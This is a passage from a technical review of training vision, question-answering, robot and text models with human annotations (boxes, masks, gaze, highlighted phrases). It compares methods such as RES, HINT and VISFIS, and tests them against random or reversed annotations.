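For the B-cos networks, the Energy loss raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by only three points, and the L1 loss did not raise it at all. When the guidance acted on the ordinary network's last layer, the Energy loss raised its lowest group accuracy from 39.6% to 56.1%. When the same loss and boxes were used at the pixels, the network's accuracy on waterbirds on land fell by almost six points. Rao and colleagues describe the pixel maps of ordinary networks as noisy and possibly hard to optimise, which may explain the difference.

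A few dozen boxes therefore helped, but where the guidance was applied mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. Even the best of these models misclassified about four in ten birds on an unfamiliar background. Rao and colleagues report no Waterbirds results with boxes on every image, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from having so few boxes.

More precise marks may not help when only a few images are annotated. Sauter and colleagues compared exact outlines with boxes, each on 8% of the PASCAL VOC images, and the boxes did better. They suggest that the classifier may benefit from the strip of surroundings inside a box.

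They also found two reasons for caution about the localisation score. The share of attribution inside the box correlated strongly with the size of the box (r = 0.82), because a box that fills most of the picture contains much of the attribution almost wherever it falls. On 100 COCO photographs with one labelled object each, a guided model placed an average of 35% of its positive attribution inside the box but only 16% on the object.

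### Inaccurate outlines and missing regions

Gao and colleagues collected annotations from people and added no errors to them. They designed the guidance loss in RES to tolerate the mistakes they expected annotators to make, such as cutting off petals or missing a flower in their wildflower example.

Let $H_i$ be 1 if the annotator marked pixel $i$ as important, −1 if the annotator marked it as unimportant, and 0 if it has no mark. Let $S_i$ be 1 for marked pixels and 0 for the rest. Let $B_i$ be 1 where the attribution $a_i$ reaches a threshold and −1 where it does not. In simplified notation, the loss is

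$$L_{\text{guide}} = \max\big(0,\ \lVert S\,(B - H) \rVert - \alpha\big) + d\big(S\,a,\ S\,h(H)\big)$$

The number α is the total disagreement allowed between the model's map and the marks. If they disagree by less than α, the first term is zero, so a good model does not have to match a few badly drawn pixels. The software sets the threshold to the value that makes the map agree best with the marks.

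The second term measures the distance $d$ between the map and the marks after the function $h$ has blurred them. The blur gives pixels near an edge intermediate target values. The RES-G version uses a fixed blur, while RES-L learns the blur during training because annotators differ in how carefully they draw.

The factor $S$ removes every unmarked pixel from both terms, so a flower that an annotator forgot to mark adds nothing to the loss, and the blur affects only pixels inside a mark. The method depends on people marking some unimportant regions too, because otherwise the loss would not penalize a model for using the background.

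Gao and colleagues tested the loss on two tasks with 100 training images each. One was to tell men from women in photographs, and the other was to tell natural scenes from urban ones. They compared the loss with an L1 loss and a cross-entropy loss, which both treat the marks as accurate. The table gives averages over five runs, in percent.

| Guidance | Gender, accuracy | Gender, overlap with marks | Scenes, accuracy | Scenes, overlap with marks |
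|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 13.7 | 93.4 | 38.6 |
| L1 | 70.0 | 16.7 | 95.0 | 39.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 69.3 | 17.6 | 94.9 | 41.3 |
| RES-G | 71.3 | 23.0 | 95.9 | 46.0 |
| RES-L | 70.4 | 23.6 | 95.5 | 44.6 |

The effect on localisation was much larger than the effect on accuracy. On the gender task, RES-G raised the overlap by about two thirds and accuracy by three points. It was only about one point more accurate than the plain L1 loss on each task, a difference close to the variation between runs. RES-L had the best overlap on the gender task but was less accurate than RES-G.

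Tolerance seemed to matter more when there were very few training images. With 10 or 20 images for the gender task, the L1 and cross-entropy losses made the models worse than training on labels alone, while RES still improved them. Gao and colleagues think the older losses overfitted the errors in the annotations. A mistake in one annotation has more influence when there are few others.

The experiment had no cleaner set of marks for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from tolerating errors. The models beat the unguided network at every allowance α from 0 to 0.3, so the allowance probably contributes little. People also marked the test images, so a model that had learned the annotators' habits would score well on overlap.

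Gao and colleagues also prove a theorem that limits how far the trained network can fall short of the best network under their loss. This limit would hold even if the marks were wrong, but the best network under the loss might then be a bad one.

### Masks from a weak teacher model

A model can also produce the annotations. *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals* (Zhang, Williams and Toni, 2024) assumes that a developer has a large training set with a shortcut and a very small one without it. The developer trains a "teacher" model on the small set and computes its attribution map for every image in the large set. Pixels with very low attribution become the mask of what to ignore. Because the teacher was trained on images without the shortcut, it should give the shortcut low attribution, so the mask should cover it.

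A second model, the student, then trains on the large set with these masks. Its guidance loss penalises the activations (outputs) of the network's convolutional layers in the masked area. These layers preserve the layout of the picture, so the software can shrink the mask to the size of each layer and apply it there. Penalising activations instead of gradients avoids computing second derivatives. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training took about a quarter as long as with gradient-based penalties.

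They tried the method on 5,232 chest X-rays of children, about two thirds of whom had pneumonia. Each training image had a text tag in a corner, "ABC" for healthy children and "XYZ" for pneumonia, and they swapped the tags in the shifted test. The smaller clean set was 1% of the training images, or about 50 X-rays. The teacher trained on it was poor, with an F1 score of 0.668.

The table gives the students' F1 scores with swapped tags for two networks, taken from the extended version of the paper (2023). Here, pixels count as irrelevant only if their attribution is less than 1% of the teacher's maximum.

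| Masks | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.426 | 0.711 |
| Random | 0.302 | 0.666 |
| Teacher trained on 1% | 0.935 | 0.898 |
| Teacher trained on 10% | 0.934 | 0.905 |
| Exact | 0.945 | 0.923 |
| None, training images without tags | 0.943 | 0.919 |

The teacher's masks missed parts of the tags and covered parts of the lungs, yet the students scored at most 0.025 lower than with exact masks. They also performed far better than the teacher. Random masks did not protect these two networks, though a third, VGG-16, still performed well with them.

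Marking more of the image did not compensate for inaccurate masks. Raising the limit from 1% to 10% of the maximum attribution made the masks cover more of the tags but also more of the lungs. With masks from the weaker teacher, the scores then fell to 0.858 and 0.854.

The results were less encouraging on 8,260 knee X-rays, which the models had to sort into five grades of arthritis. With the teacher's masks, only DenseNet-121 stayed reasonably accurate, and it still relied somewhat on the tags. VGG-16 used the tags, and ResNet-18 did not train well. The guidance method mattered at least as much as the masks. With shuffled tags, ResNet-18 was off by an average of 1.64 grades without guidance. With exact masks, it was off by 1.22 grades using the gradient penalty and 0.61 using the activation penalty.

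On handwritten digits with a corner patch, mask quality made little difference. Accuracy with shuffled patches was 81.9% without guidance, 97.9% with exact masks, 96.5% with masks from the weaker teacher and 96.1% with random masks. A method can therefore look robust to bad annotations on an easy task where almost any penalty would help.

Zhang and colleagues tuned λ on images with swapped or shuffled shortcuts, so their results are somewhat optimistic. A developer could instead tune on some of the clean images, but finding images without the shortcut requires at least suspecting what the shortcut is.

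### Incomplete and arbitrary marks

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on the same damaged marks in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. They used the handwritten digits and a similar set of small clothing pictures. Images in both sets had a decoy square that revealed the class in training but not in the test. Correct marks covered the whole decoy, incomplete marks covered part of it, and arbitrary marks carried no useful information about it.

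Without guidance, accuracy was 78.9% on the digits and 58.3% on the clothes. The table gives the change in percentage points for each method and type of mark.

| Method | Digits, arbitrary | Digits, incomplete | Digits, correct | Clothes, arbitrary | Clothes, incomplete | Clothes, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +3.3 | +19.6 | +19.9 | +1.4 | +24.2 | +31.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | −4.2 | +9.5 | +18.5 | +7.9 | +12.4 | +20.3 |
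| Penalty of Shao and colleagues | −22.1 | +17.2 | +20.2 | −37.3 | +16.0 | +29.3 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | +17.8 | +17.9 | +18.2 | +12.2 | +16.8 | +18.4 |
| Reward for relevant regions | +4.1 | +17.7 | +17.7 | −3.2 | +21.0 | −0.1 |
| Altered copies | +0.3 | +6.7 | +20.0 | −1.2 | +3.4 | +29.4 |

Incomplete marks helped in every case. Friedrich and colleagues describe them as nearly as good as correct ones, which is true mainly for the digits, and even there not for every method. On the clothes, the gradient penalty lost about a fifth of its benefit, and Shao and colleagues' penalty lost almost half.

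Degraded annotations hurt CAIPI's approach, which adds altered copies to the training data, more than the other methods. If a mark covers half of the decoy square, the software changes only that half, and the other half still reveals the class in every copy. A gradient penalty on half of the square probably works better because the network responds to the square as a whole, so weakening its response to one part weakens its response to the rest.

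The methods differed more when the marks were arbitrary. The gradient penalty and the altered copies hardly changed accuracy, which is the best possible result when the marks contain no information. The penalty of Shao and colleagues lowered accuracy to about 57% on the digits and 21% on the clothes. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that training collapsed. Both averages are above the 10% expected from guessing, so perhaps it collapsed in only some of the five runs.

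On the digits, the contextual decomposition penalty helped almost as much with arbitrary marks as with correct ones. Most of its benefit there therefore cannot come from what the marks indicate, and its results with correct marks are weak evidence that the marks were useful. Friedrich and colleagues don't explain why the reward method gained 21 points on the clothes with incomplete marks and none with correct ones.

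They also varied the number of marks. The gradient penalty needed only a few dozen marked images to overcome the decoy, while training on altered copies needed considerably more. Sparse, incomplete marks, which are the easiest to collect, therefore work better with a penalty on the attribution map than with changes to the data.

On photographs of skin lesions, all six methods reduced the average attribution on the coloured patches, but none improved on the 88.4% accuracy reached without guidance, even with correct marks. One possible reason is that nobody had marked the dark corners of the photographs, another potential shortcut. The maps of a model trained with the gradient penalty highlighted these corners.

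The measured drop in attribution also depended on which map was used. The Grad-CAM penalty reduced the score for patches from 35.2 to 0.9 when Friedrich and colleagues computed it with Grad-CAM, the map that the penalty acts on. With LIME, which played no part in the training, the score fell only from 63.6 to 34.7. A localisation score computed with the same map as the guidance loss can therefore greatly overstate how much a model has changed.

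### Misplaced clicks

In *GuidedAttention*, Murooka, Nakajo and colleagues (2026) studied clicks that guide a robot arm. In one of their simulated tasks, the arm places a flexible ring over a pole. A person demonstrates the task 30 times by remote control and, in the first camera frame of each demonstration, clicks the lowest part of the ring and the base of the pole. Tracking software follows the ring through the remaining frames. The network learns to predict both points from the camera image and to use them to choose the arm's movements.

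While the robot is working, a person can correct the predicted points by clicking in the first frame. The corrected points replace the predicted ones as input to the part of the network that generates movements. A wrong click can therefore cause a wrong movement immediately, whereas a wrong mask in a guidance loss affects only training.

Murooka and colleagues moved these corrective clicks by random amounts but did not move the clicks in the training data. The test used new pole positions and a table covered in coloured patches. With accurate clicks, the robot succeeded in 83.3% of attempts, compared with 10.0% for a similar network without the points. Errors of 8 pixels, in images of 320 × 224 pixels, lowered the success rate by about 20 percentage points, but it was still more than 40 percentage points above that of the networks that did not use such points. Each rate comes from 30 attempts,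 so a drop of 20 percentage points means six more failures.

A separate test added noise to the tracked points both during training and while the robot was operating. An error of 8 pixels lowered the success rate by about 30 percentage points, but it remained more than 20 percentage points above those of the other networks. The noise resembles the errors of a poor tracker more than those of a careless annotator, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect during training from its effect afterwards.

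Leaving out a click could be worse than misplacing it. The robot succeeded in 56.7% of attempts when a person corrected only the pole, and in 16.7% when a person corrected only the ring. Networks trained with six points needed nearly all of them corrected, with a success rate of 16.7% after two corrections, 50.0% after four and 80.0% after six. Asking annotators for more points therefore gives them more chances to leave one out. When a person corrected every point, the success rate was 96.7% with four points and 83.3% with two, but six points did no better than two.

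Even accurate clicks lowered the success rate if the network had not learned to use them. Training normally switches at random between the network's own points and points that people clicked. Murooka and colleagues trained a version that used only its own points, then tested it on three tasks under familiar conditions. It succeeded in 81.1% of attempts without human correction and in 25.5% with it.

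### Errors that these experiments leave out

The deliberate errors were either uniform, like boxes enlarged on every image, or unrelated to the answer, like clicks moved in random directions. None of these studies tested errors that correlate with the shortcut, such as a rim of water inside every waterbird's outline.

Rao and colleagues also did not test marks attached to the wrong class, or boxes of the right size placed beside the object. They made boxes too large but never too small, so their results don't show what happens when a mark cuts off a bird's bill. They tested small numbers of annotations and coarse annotations separately, but a developer with a small budget is likely to have both problems at once. With only 25 boxes, a single bad one is 4% of the annotations.

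## Tests with random, reversed and uniform annotations

Adding annotations to training does more than teach the model which regions to use. The guidance loss competes with the classification loss, so the model fits its labels less closely. Some methods also add rounds of training or extra images. Any of these changes can raise accuracy on test data that differs from the training data, regardless of which regions the annotations mark.

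Researchers can separate these effects by training another model with the same loss, images and settings but with meaningless annotations. The difference between this model and one trained without annotations is the effect of the procedure, and the difference between it and one trained with real annotations is the effect of what people marked. For example, when Zhang and colleagues tested digits with a corner patch, random masks gave most of the gain that exact masks did, so the content of the masks accounted for little of it.

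An annotation can be meaningless in several ways. Random annotations assign importance by chance. Reversed annotations swap important and unimportant regions, so they should harm a model that follows them. Uniform annotations treat every region alike. Central annotations always mark the middle of the image. Shuffled annotations pair each image with the marks from another image, which preserves the marks' usual size and shape.

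### Ranking losses for questions about images

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question and picks an answer from a long list. Such models can often do well without using the photograph. For example, if most bananas in the training photographs are yellow, "yellow" is a good answer to any question about the colour of bananas. Because this shortcut lies in the question, people can't mark it in the photograph and can only mark the regions the model should use instead.

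VQA-CP tests for this shortcut by rearranging the questions in the VQAv2 dataset so that common answers in the training set are less common in the test set. For questions that begin "What sport", the most common answer might be tennis in the training set and volleyball in the test set.

In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried to make a model called UpDn rely more on images. They took their annotations from an earlier experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer a question about it. The annotations cover 40,554 image-question pairs, about 6% of the data.

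UpDn does not work on pixels. An object detector first proposes rectangular regions and describes each one with a list of numbers. HINT, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, gives each region $k$ a human score

$$s_k = \frac{E_{\text{in}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}$$

where $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average value of the human map inside the region and $E_{\text{out}}$ is the average outside it. With averages of 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside, the score is 0.75. The software also computes the model's own score $\alpha_k$ by adding up the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that describe the region. It then compares the regions in pairs and collects the set $S$ of pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order from people:

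$$L_{\text{guide}} = \sum_{(r,\,r') \in S} |\alpha_{r'} - \alpha_r|$$

Suppose people looked more at the bananas than at the fruit stand, but the model's scores are 0.2 for the bananas and 0.5 for the stand. This pair adds 0.3 to HINT's loss. If the scores were swapped, it would add nothing. HINT compares rankings because human scores lie between 0 and 1, while gradients have no fixed range.

Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR) is a related method that Wu and Mooney published in the same year. It needs only a division into important and unimportant regions, and it penalises the model if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. It also penalises the model if the region that matters most for the correct answer supports a wrong answer more strongly.

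HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. Selvaraju and colleagues attributed the gain to better use of the picture, but two of their results fit that explanation poorly. Accuracy rose by 22 points on yes-or-no questions but fell slightly on questions answered with a number, many of which require looking and counting. The rank correlation between the model's scores and people's was only 0.06 after training, up from 0.007, where 1 is perfect agreement. They did not test meaningless annotations.

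### The same gain without meaningful annotations

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested reversed and random annotations, a control that had been missing. They took trained UpDn models and trained them further with HINT or SCR on the questions that had annotations. For the reversed annotations, they subtracted each human score from 1. For the random ones, they drew a number between 0 and 1 for every region, either once at the start or anew in each pass through the data.

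The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. VQAv2 is the ordinary test, in which the answer frequencies match those in training.

| Annotations | VQA-CP test, HINT | VQA-CP test, SCR | VQA-CP training, HINT | VQA-CP training, SCR | VQAv2, HINT | VQAv2, SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
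| Reversed | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

The regions people marked therefore account for at most 0.2 points of HINT's 8.1-point gain on VQA-CP and for none of SCR's gain. The reversed annotations are especially strong evidence of this, because a model that followed them would rely less on the relevant regions.

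The HINT model trained with human annotations and each of the three trained with meaningless ones were both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of questions. The three models with meaningless annotations matched one another more often, on 94% to 97% of questions. Human annotations therefore changed some predictions, but they improved about as many as they made worse.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to forgetting. Suppose "no" is the right answer to 70% of yes-or-no questions in training and 30% in the test. Without looking at the image, a model that always answers "no" is right on 30% of the test questions, and one that guesses at random is right on half. Anything that weakens the tendency to answer "no" will raise accuracy on this test. It will also lower accuracy on the training data and on VQAv2, where the tendency is useful, and the table shows both drops.

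The breakdown by question type supports this account. "No" is more common than "yes" in the VQA-CP training set and less common in the test set. HINT raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2% with human annotations and to about 67% with meaningless ones. Accuracy on the other types changed by less than two points.

The SCR results give one sign that the human annotations contained useful information. On questions whose answer was not yes, no or a number, accuracy was 47.2% without annotations, 48.0% with human ones and 45.1% with random ones. Random annotations gave a larger gain on yes-or-no questions, so the difference disappears in overall accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues do not test whether this difference could be due to chance.

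If forgetting is the cause, annotations should be unnecessary. To check this, Shrestha and colleagues added a penalty that treats every answer as wrong:

$$L = \text{BCE}(p, y) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(p, 0)$$

Here $p$ is the list of scores for all possible answers, $y$ is the list of correct scores, and BCE is the cross-entropy computed for each answer separately. The second term penalises any score above zero, including that of the right answer. With this penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, accuracy on VQA-CP reached 48.9%, as good as HINT and SCR. Accuracy on VQAv2 was 62.6%, so the penalty lowered accuracy there less than HINT or SCR did.

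The penalty pushes the highest scores down the most, and in a model strongly biased toward certain answers, those answers often have the highest scores. But minimising the objective does not require the model to forget its bias. With $\lambda = 1$, a network that minimised the objective exactly would halve every score and still give the same answers, so the gain must depend on how the weights move during the brief extra training. Shrestha and colleagues infer the forgetting from the pattern of accuracies and do not observe it directly.

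They also argue that a model that really used the picture would improve on both training and test data. This argument is less convincing than the control experiment, because a model that stops using a shortcut loses accuracy wherever the shortcut still works.

Human annotations improved localisation a little. With them, the region that most affected the answer was among the three most relevant regions for 30% of the HINT model's correct answers and 20% of the SCR model's. These shares are low, but higher than with meaningless annotations.

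### Objectives that depend on the annotations

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) showed in *VISFIS* that other losses can make better use of the annotations. Their method combines four objectives and blanks out a region by replacing every number in its description with −1.

- Sufficiency: when the unimportant regions are blank, the model should still give the right answer.
- Uncertainty: when the important regions are blank, the model should give every answer about the same probability.
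- Invariance: unimportant regions should have little attribution, much as with the gradient penalty.
- Alignment: the attribution map should have the same proportions as the human scores.

The tests of VISFIS used three collections. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, with exact masks of the objects each question is about. GQA has photographs with boxes around the relevant objects. VQA-HAT uses the sharpening maps described above, and the results here exclude its yes-or-no and number questions. Each collection has a shifted test with different answer frequencies. The table gives accuracy on these tests in percent.

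| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Labels, with random regions blanked out afresh each time | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VISFIS, real annotations | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VISFIS, random annotations | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

On CLEVR-XAI, training with real annotations raised accuracy by 7.0 points, while training with random ones lowered it by 3.5. The 10.5-point difference shows that the model responds to what the annotations mark, but it overstates the benefit of using them, because the practical alternative is to train without annotations. Blanking out a new random set of regions each time requires no annotations and reached 39.1% accuracy. Compared with the better of the two models trained without annotations, VISFIS gained 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.1 on GQA and 1.9 on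 VQA-HAT.

The gain was also smaller with a stronger network. LXMERT, which was pretrained on other images and text, reached 73.8% on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test with labels only, 74.8% with VISFIS and 71.8% with random annotations. HINT reached 74.6%, so the choice of loss made little difference for LXMERT.

HINT and SCR did not repeat the large gains they made on VQA-CP. This may be because Ying and colleagues chose all settings on questions with the same answer frequencies as the training data, where forgetting those frequencies lowers accuracy. The missing yes-or-no questions cannot fully explain the result, because HINT did no better than training on labels alone on VQA-HAT, even when all question types were included.

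Ying and colleagues tested which objectives depended on the annotations by giving random annotations to one objective and real annotations to the other three. The table gives accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test.

| Objective with random annotations | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| None | 43.8 |
| Invariance | 44.2 |
| Uncertainty | 41.9 |
| Alignment | 39.6 |
| Sufficiency | 36.7 |

Random annotations did the most harm to the sufficiency objective, which trains the model to answer with part of the picture blanked out. Suppose a question is about two objects and the software blanks out each region with probability one half. Both objects remain visible in a quarter of cases. If the random regions stay the same throughout training, three quarters of such questions can never be answered from the blanked picture, and the model can lower its loss on them only by guessing or memorising. If the software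 draws new regions in each pass, every question can be answered some of the time. This probably explains why redrawn random regions helped and fixed ones did harm.

Random annotations for the invariance objective did no harm. VISFIS scales each attribution map to a fixed length before applying the objective's penalty, so when regions are marked at random, the penalty mainly favours maps that concentrate on a few regions, wherever these are. That probably does little harm on questions about a few objects. VISFIS's overall gain is therefore not evidence that the invariance objective used people's annotations.

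### Agreement with people is a poor guide to accuracy

VISFIS gave the most accurate model on CLEVR-XAI, but its attribution maps agreed less with the annotations (rank correlation 0.23) than those of the model trained on labels alone (0.29). The alignment objective alone raised the correlation to 0.37 but reached a lower accuracy than VISFIS, 41.6%.

Ying and colleagues attribute such results to whether the maps were faithful. They tested this by keeping only each map's highest-scoring regions, which should preserve the model's confidence if the map is faithful, and by removing those regions, which should reduce it. Across four million predictions, those with faithful maps had about a 90% chance of being right when the map agreed fully with people and about a 12.5% chance when it disagreed as much as possible. When the map was unfaithful, agreement was barely related to accuracy. These are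 correlations, so they don't prove that changing a faithful map would correct the answer.

Developers who have no shifted test set might hope to predict accuracy on shifted data from other signs that a model uses the right evidence. Ying and colleagues tried three: accuracy with only the important regions visible, stability when unimportant regions change, and confidence when only unimportant regions are visible. Across many models, ordinary test accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data. Predictions that also used the three measures had a correlation of 0.852, so the measures did not improve the prediction.

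Later work shows a similar gap between localisation and accuracy. *CAMAL* (2026) uses segmentation masks to train a model's attention, and reports that this mainly improved the attention, with smaller and less consistent gains on the task.

### Correct marks on faulty descriptions

Even a correctly placed mark helps little if the model receives a wrong description of the marked region. If the object detector mistakes a cow for a horse, a mark on that region trains the model to answer a question about a cow from a description of a horse. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that only 30% of the GQA training questions had correct descriptions of everything they were about.

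Converting people's annotations into labels for detected regions introduced another error. Most methods count a region as important if it overlaps enough with the marked object, regardless of what the detector identified there. This rule marked an average of 5.4 regions per question as important. When Reich and Schultz also required the name and attributes to match, the average was 2.6, so more than half of the regions marked by position alone were irrelevant.

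They corrected both problems by describing each region in words, such as its name and colour, and adding or correcting the relevant objects in the training data. They left the test data as the detector produced it, but also reported results for the questions with complete and correct descriptions. The table gives percent accuracy for these questions on the shifted test. "Position" and "content" are the two rules for deciding which regions count as important.

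| Method | Original descriptions, position | Corrected descriptions, position | Corrected descriptions, content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| VISFIS | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| Attention alignment | 55.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 |

Correcting the descriptions raised accuracy by 6.6 points for models trained on labels alone. VISFIS's advantage over those models also grew, from 1.7 points to 3.9 with the position rule and 6.3 with the content rule. Switching from the position rule to the content rule changed only the accuracy of the marks, so the 2.4-point gain cannot come from the general effects of adding a guidance loss. The same switch added less than a point for HINT and SCR, which fits the earlier finding that they make little use of what people mark.

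Attention alignment trains UpDn to bring the weights it gives to image regions closer to the human scores. Selvaraju and colleagues had found that a version of this method did not help on VQA-CP, and argued that later layers could ignore the regions the model attended to. With corrected descriptions and accurate region annotations, attention alignment scored 3.7 points higher than training on labels alone.

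Reich and Schultz found no consistent benefit from the same corrections on VQA-HAT. The object annotations for its photographs use only 80 names, compared with 1,702 in GQA, and its human maps don't identify objects. Many of its questions also need common sense, so it is less clear what counts as relevant. The corrections are a tool for analysis because they require a list of what each training picture actually contains.

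### Gaze targets for robots

Uniform and central annotations have had a recent test on robot arms. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, recorded where 20 people looked while they controlled a robot through its cameras. The collection has 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. The robot's model receives an instruction and several camera images, which it divides into patches. A guidance loss compares the model's attention $S_j$ to each patch $j$ with the share $G_j$ of the operator's gaze on that patch:

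$$L_{\text{guide}} = \lambda \sum_j G_j \log \frac{G_j}{S_j}$$

The robot needs gaze data only during training. In 100 attempts at each of 18 tasks, training with gaze data raised the average success rate from 48.1% to 58.6%. The gain was 11 points under familiar conditions and 10 points when objects had moved or the scene looked different, so gaze data seems to have improved the robot's general skill more than its ability to handle changes.

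For six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues replaced the recorded gaze with other targets, including gaze predicted by an existing model.

| Target for attention | Average success, % |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5 |
| Real gaze | 73.5 |
| Predicted gaze | 67.2 |
| Centre of the image | 55.5 |
| Uniform | 49.5 |

Real gaze gave the highest success on every task, and both meaningless targets, central and uniform, gave lower average success than no target. If these figures also come from 100 attempts per task, the four-point drop with central targets could be due to chance, but uniform targets lowered success on all six tasks. Predicted gaze gave more than half the benefit of real gaze without anyone recording an operator's eyes.

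Uniform targets do harm because they train the model to attend equally to every part of the image. Suppose an image has four patches, and the model puts 97% of its attention on the cup and 1% on each of the other patches. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is 0.03 if the operator looked only at the cup and 2.08 if the target is uniform. Training with the uniform target therefore moves the model's attention away from the cup. A mask that covers the whole image does not have this effect with the Energy loss.

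The real gaze targets contained errors too. An operator saw only one camera view at a time, so software worked out the corresponding point in the other views. For the wrist cameras, it succeeded 71% of the time on the right and 79% on the left. When it failed, it used a central target. Central targets alone gave no benefit, but training evidently still worked when a substantial share of them was mixed with better targets.

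Setting the strength of the loss badly reduced success as much as using meaningless targets. With real gaze, average success was 73.5% at $\lambda = 0.001$, 58.0% at 0.01 and 38.0% at 10. Raising $\lambda$ tenfold from its best value removed the whole benefit, and the highest value did worse than uniform targets. People do not look at everything that matters, so a model trained too strongly to match their gaze has to neglect the rest. *Gaze-VLM* (2025), which uses gaze to train models that interpret first-person footage, gives a similar explanation for why a moderate strength worked best.

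*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (2026) uses gaze more loosely. An annotating model writes reasoning steps tied to parts of an image, and another model trains on them. Writing a step for every point where a person looked gave closer agreement with human gaze but lower accuracy than writing steps for only some of the points. Letting the annotating model choose among the points and add its own regions gave the best accuracy. The study also shuffled the gaze records between examples, a control that Pani and colleagues did not include. It would have shown how much of their gain came simply from concentrating the robot's attention on a few patches.

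### A teacher who flips a coin

Random feedback can do more damage when it determines the labels. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) alter a training image until the classifier changes its prediction, then show both versions to a teacher. If the teacher decides that the alteration changed the feature that defines the class, the altered image gets the new label. Otherwise, it keeps the old one. The classifier then trains on the enlarged set.

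One test used pictures of a small square on a plain background. The brightness of the square determined the class, and the brightness of the background was the shortcut. Three kinds of teacher improved the classifier: a human, a program that checked whether the alteration to the picture fell inside a mask of the square, and a model trained on data without the shortcut. A teacher that decided at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

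Bender and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not merely from having more images. But the random teacher is a harsh control, because half of its decisions give a new image the wrong label. Their test with random alterations that keep the correct label is a fairer comparison for the effect of extra images. On a version of the squares with a stronger shortcut, accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and background was 51.1% at first, 54.9% with random alterations and 94.5% with the full method.

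### Why meaningless annotations help in some settings and hurt in others

The choice of test partly explains why the results differ. On VQA-CP, relying on habits learned in training is often worse than guessing, so a general disturbance to the model can raise accuracy. A robot has no such habit to lose, and spreading its attention over the whole table only makes it perform worse. But random annotations still did harm in VISFIS's tests, which also changed the answer frequencies, so the training loss must matter as well.

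HINT's loss can fall without the model following the annotations. In the banana example, dividing both scores by ten reduces the loss from 0.3 to 0.03, although the order is still wrong. Random and reversed annotations can therefore make the model less sensitive to its input in general, much as human ones do. The alignment objective in VISFIS depends only on the proportions of the map, so the model can't improve it by shrinking every score and has to move its attribution towards the marked regions. In GazeAct, the attention always adds up to one, so a model can give a patch more attention only by taking it from others. The sufficiency objective and the coin-flipping teacher constrain the model further by training it to give particular answers.

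A loss that forces the model to follow the annotations can teach it more when they are right, but also does more damage when they are wrong. Harm from random annotations therefore suggests that a method is using them. However, a method can use annotations without showing this harm. In the tests of Friedrich and colleagues, the gradient penalty worked well with correct annotations and did little harm with arbitrary ones. Annotating pixels that the model hardly uses does little to worsen its performance.

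## Experiments with highlighted words and written rules

Feature feedback on text ranges from a phrase highlighted in one film review to a rule that labels tens of thousands of sentences.

### Highlighted phrases as extra constraints

Zaidan and colleagues used their highlighted film reviews to train a support vector machine that gives every word a weight and predicts from the sum of the weights. For each highlighted phrase, the software made a copy of the review without that phrase. The classifier was trained to be less confident about the copy than about the original. CAIPI instead changes irrelevant material and keeps the label.

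Let $x$ be the word vector of the review, $v$ the word vector of the copy and $w$ the list of word weights. Let $y$ be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The constraint is

$$y\,(w \cdot x - w \cdot v) \ge \mu\,(1 - \xi)$$

where μ is the required drop in confidence. The number ξ, which cannot be negative, measures how far the classifier falls short of that requirement. The training objective includes a charge proportional to ξ, so the classifier can disregard a highlight that fits badly with the rest of the data.

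The review and its copy differ only in the deleted words, so the constraint applies to the total weight of those words. If an annotator highlights "the romance was enchanting", the weights of the four words should add up to at least μ. "The" and "was" are just as common in negative reviews, which keeps their weights small, so "enchanting" should get most of the weight. A highlight that includes a few irrelevant words therefore does little harm.

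One of the researchers highlighted phrases in 1,800 reviews, an average of 8.55 per review. After training on 1,600 of them, the classifier was 92.2% accurate on other reviews, compared with 88.5% without the highlights. The highlights removed about a third of the errors. With highlights on only half of the training reviews, accuracy was 91.7%.

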